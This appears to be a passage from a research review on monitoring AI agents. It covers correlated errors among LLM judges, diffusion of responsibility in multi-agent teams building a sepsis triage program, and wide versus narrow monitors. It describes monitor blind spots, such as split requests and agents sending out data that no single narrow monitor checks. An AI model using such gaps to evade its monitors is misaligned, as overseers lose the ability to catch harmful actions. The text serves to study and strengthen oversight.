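Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models made errors with a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

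Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about what one sentence implies about another. As a panel, the models were worth slightly more than two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main set, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

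Models from different developers can still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were almost equally correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) and among three Gemini models (0.40). Combining leading models with weaker ones produced more independent errors, though on one of two datasets the larger mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

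Disagreement among models does not show which one is right either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote on 84.3%. On about 14% of the questions, then, at least one model had the right answer but the vote did not select it.

Models can agree and still miss a mistake, even when they are checking an experiment. Two leading models approved all 40 question types in an early version of Xu's test. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could therefore beat chance without looking for a leak. After fixing this, Xu had to withdraw several findings.

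All the models in these studies judged the same material. R, S and A read different logs, so their errors may be less correlated, but these studies did not measure that. The results apply more directly to the duplication that protects a team against faulty monitors. An overlap of three does not help if all three models miss the same entry in the log they share.

### When nobody takes responsibility for the whole

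Dividing the work can also change what each model tries to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have prevented the failure if the agents had used it. In a third of the runs, the agents detected a problem but never corrected the error.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trace part of such neglect to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They studied teams doing tasks, not teams of monitors. In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs that could not both be met. Either a single agent did the work, or a manager divided it among eight agents.

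With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harmful results, or try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. Teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

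Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program. Monitors have a different job, but they could fail in a similar way. R might check file reads and S might check messages, each correctly, while neither checks whether the agent sent out what it had read. Someone must be explicitly assigned to check the combination and have the authority to ask for missing evidence.

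### One wide monitor or several narrow ones

For a short run, the evidence favours one monitor with a wide view. It can connect events that look harmless separately, and it did this well in the benchmark when its instructions directed it to the agent's actions. Hu and Wang also found that detection from single fragments can fall to chance. In a long run, the extra material a wide monitor has to read can outweigh this advantage. None of these studies compared a wide monitor with a team of narrow ones on the same logs, so the run length at which the team becomes better is unknown.

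Each narrow monitor has less to read and can look for something specific, but errors accumulate across the team. Suppose R, S and A each extract their one fact correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, and a program applies the rule. The team recognises run 110 only if all three are right, which happens about 86% of the time. A wide monitor with a similar rate of false alarms is better only if it catches more than 86% of such violations, which long logs can make harder.

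What the narrow monitors report matters as much as how many there are. As the running example showed, suspicion scores can understate a violation that exists only when facts are combined. Reports of facts, such as "customer file read" and "no approval", keep the information needed to apply the rule. A program can then compare those facts, which avoids the difficulty Xu's models had in choosing what to compare.

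For some rules, such as one against paraphrasing customer files, there are no such simple facts to report. A possible compromise is the benchmark's monitor that reads quotations. One model reads everything so far and copies out at least five relevant passages, and a second model judges only those passages and the original task. With thresholds set in advance, this arrangement had the best timing on split requests of the four monitors in the table and caught 92% of those runs. But the second model cannot consider any passage that the first leaves out. When run on another model, Qwen3.6 27B, the arrangement caught only 86% of the split requests, even with the threshold chosen after the results were in. On the same terms, a single monitor that read everything and judged the agent's action caught 95%.
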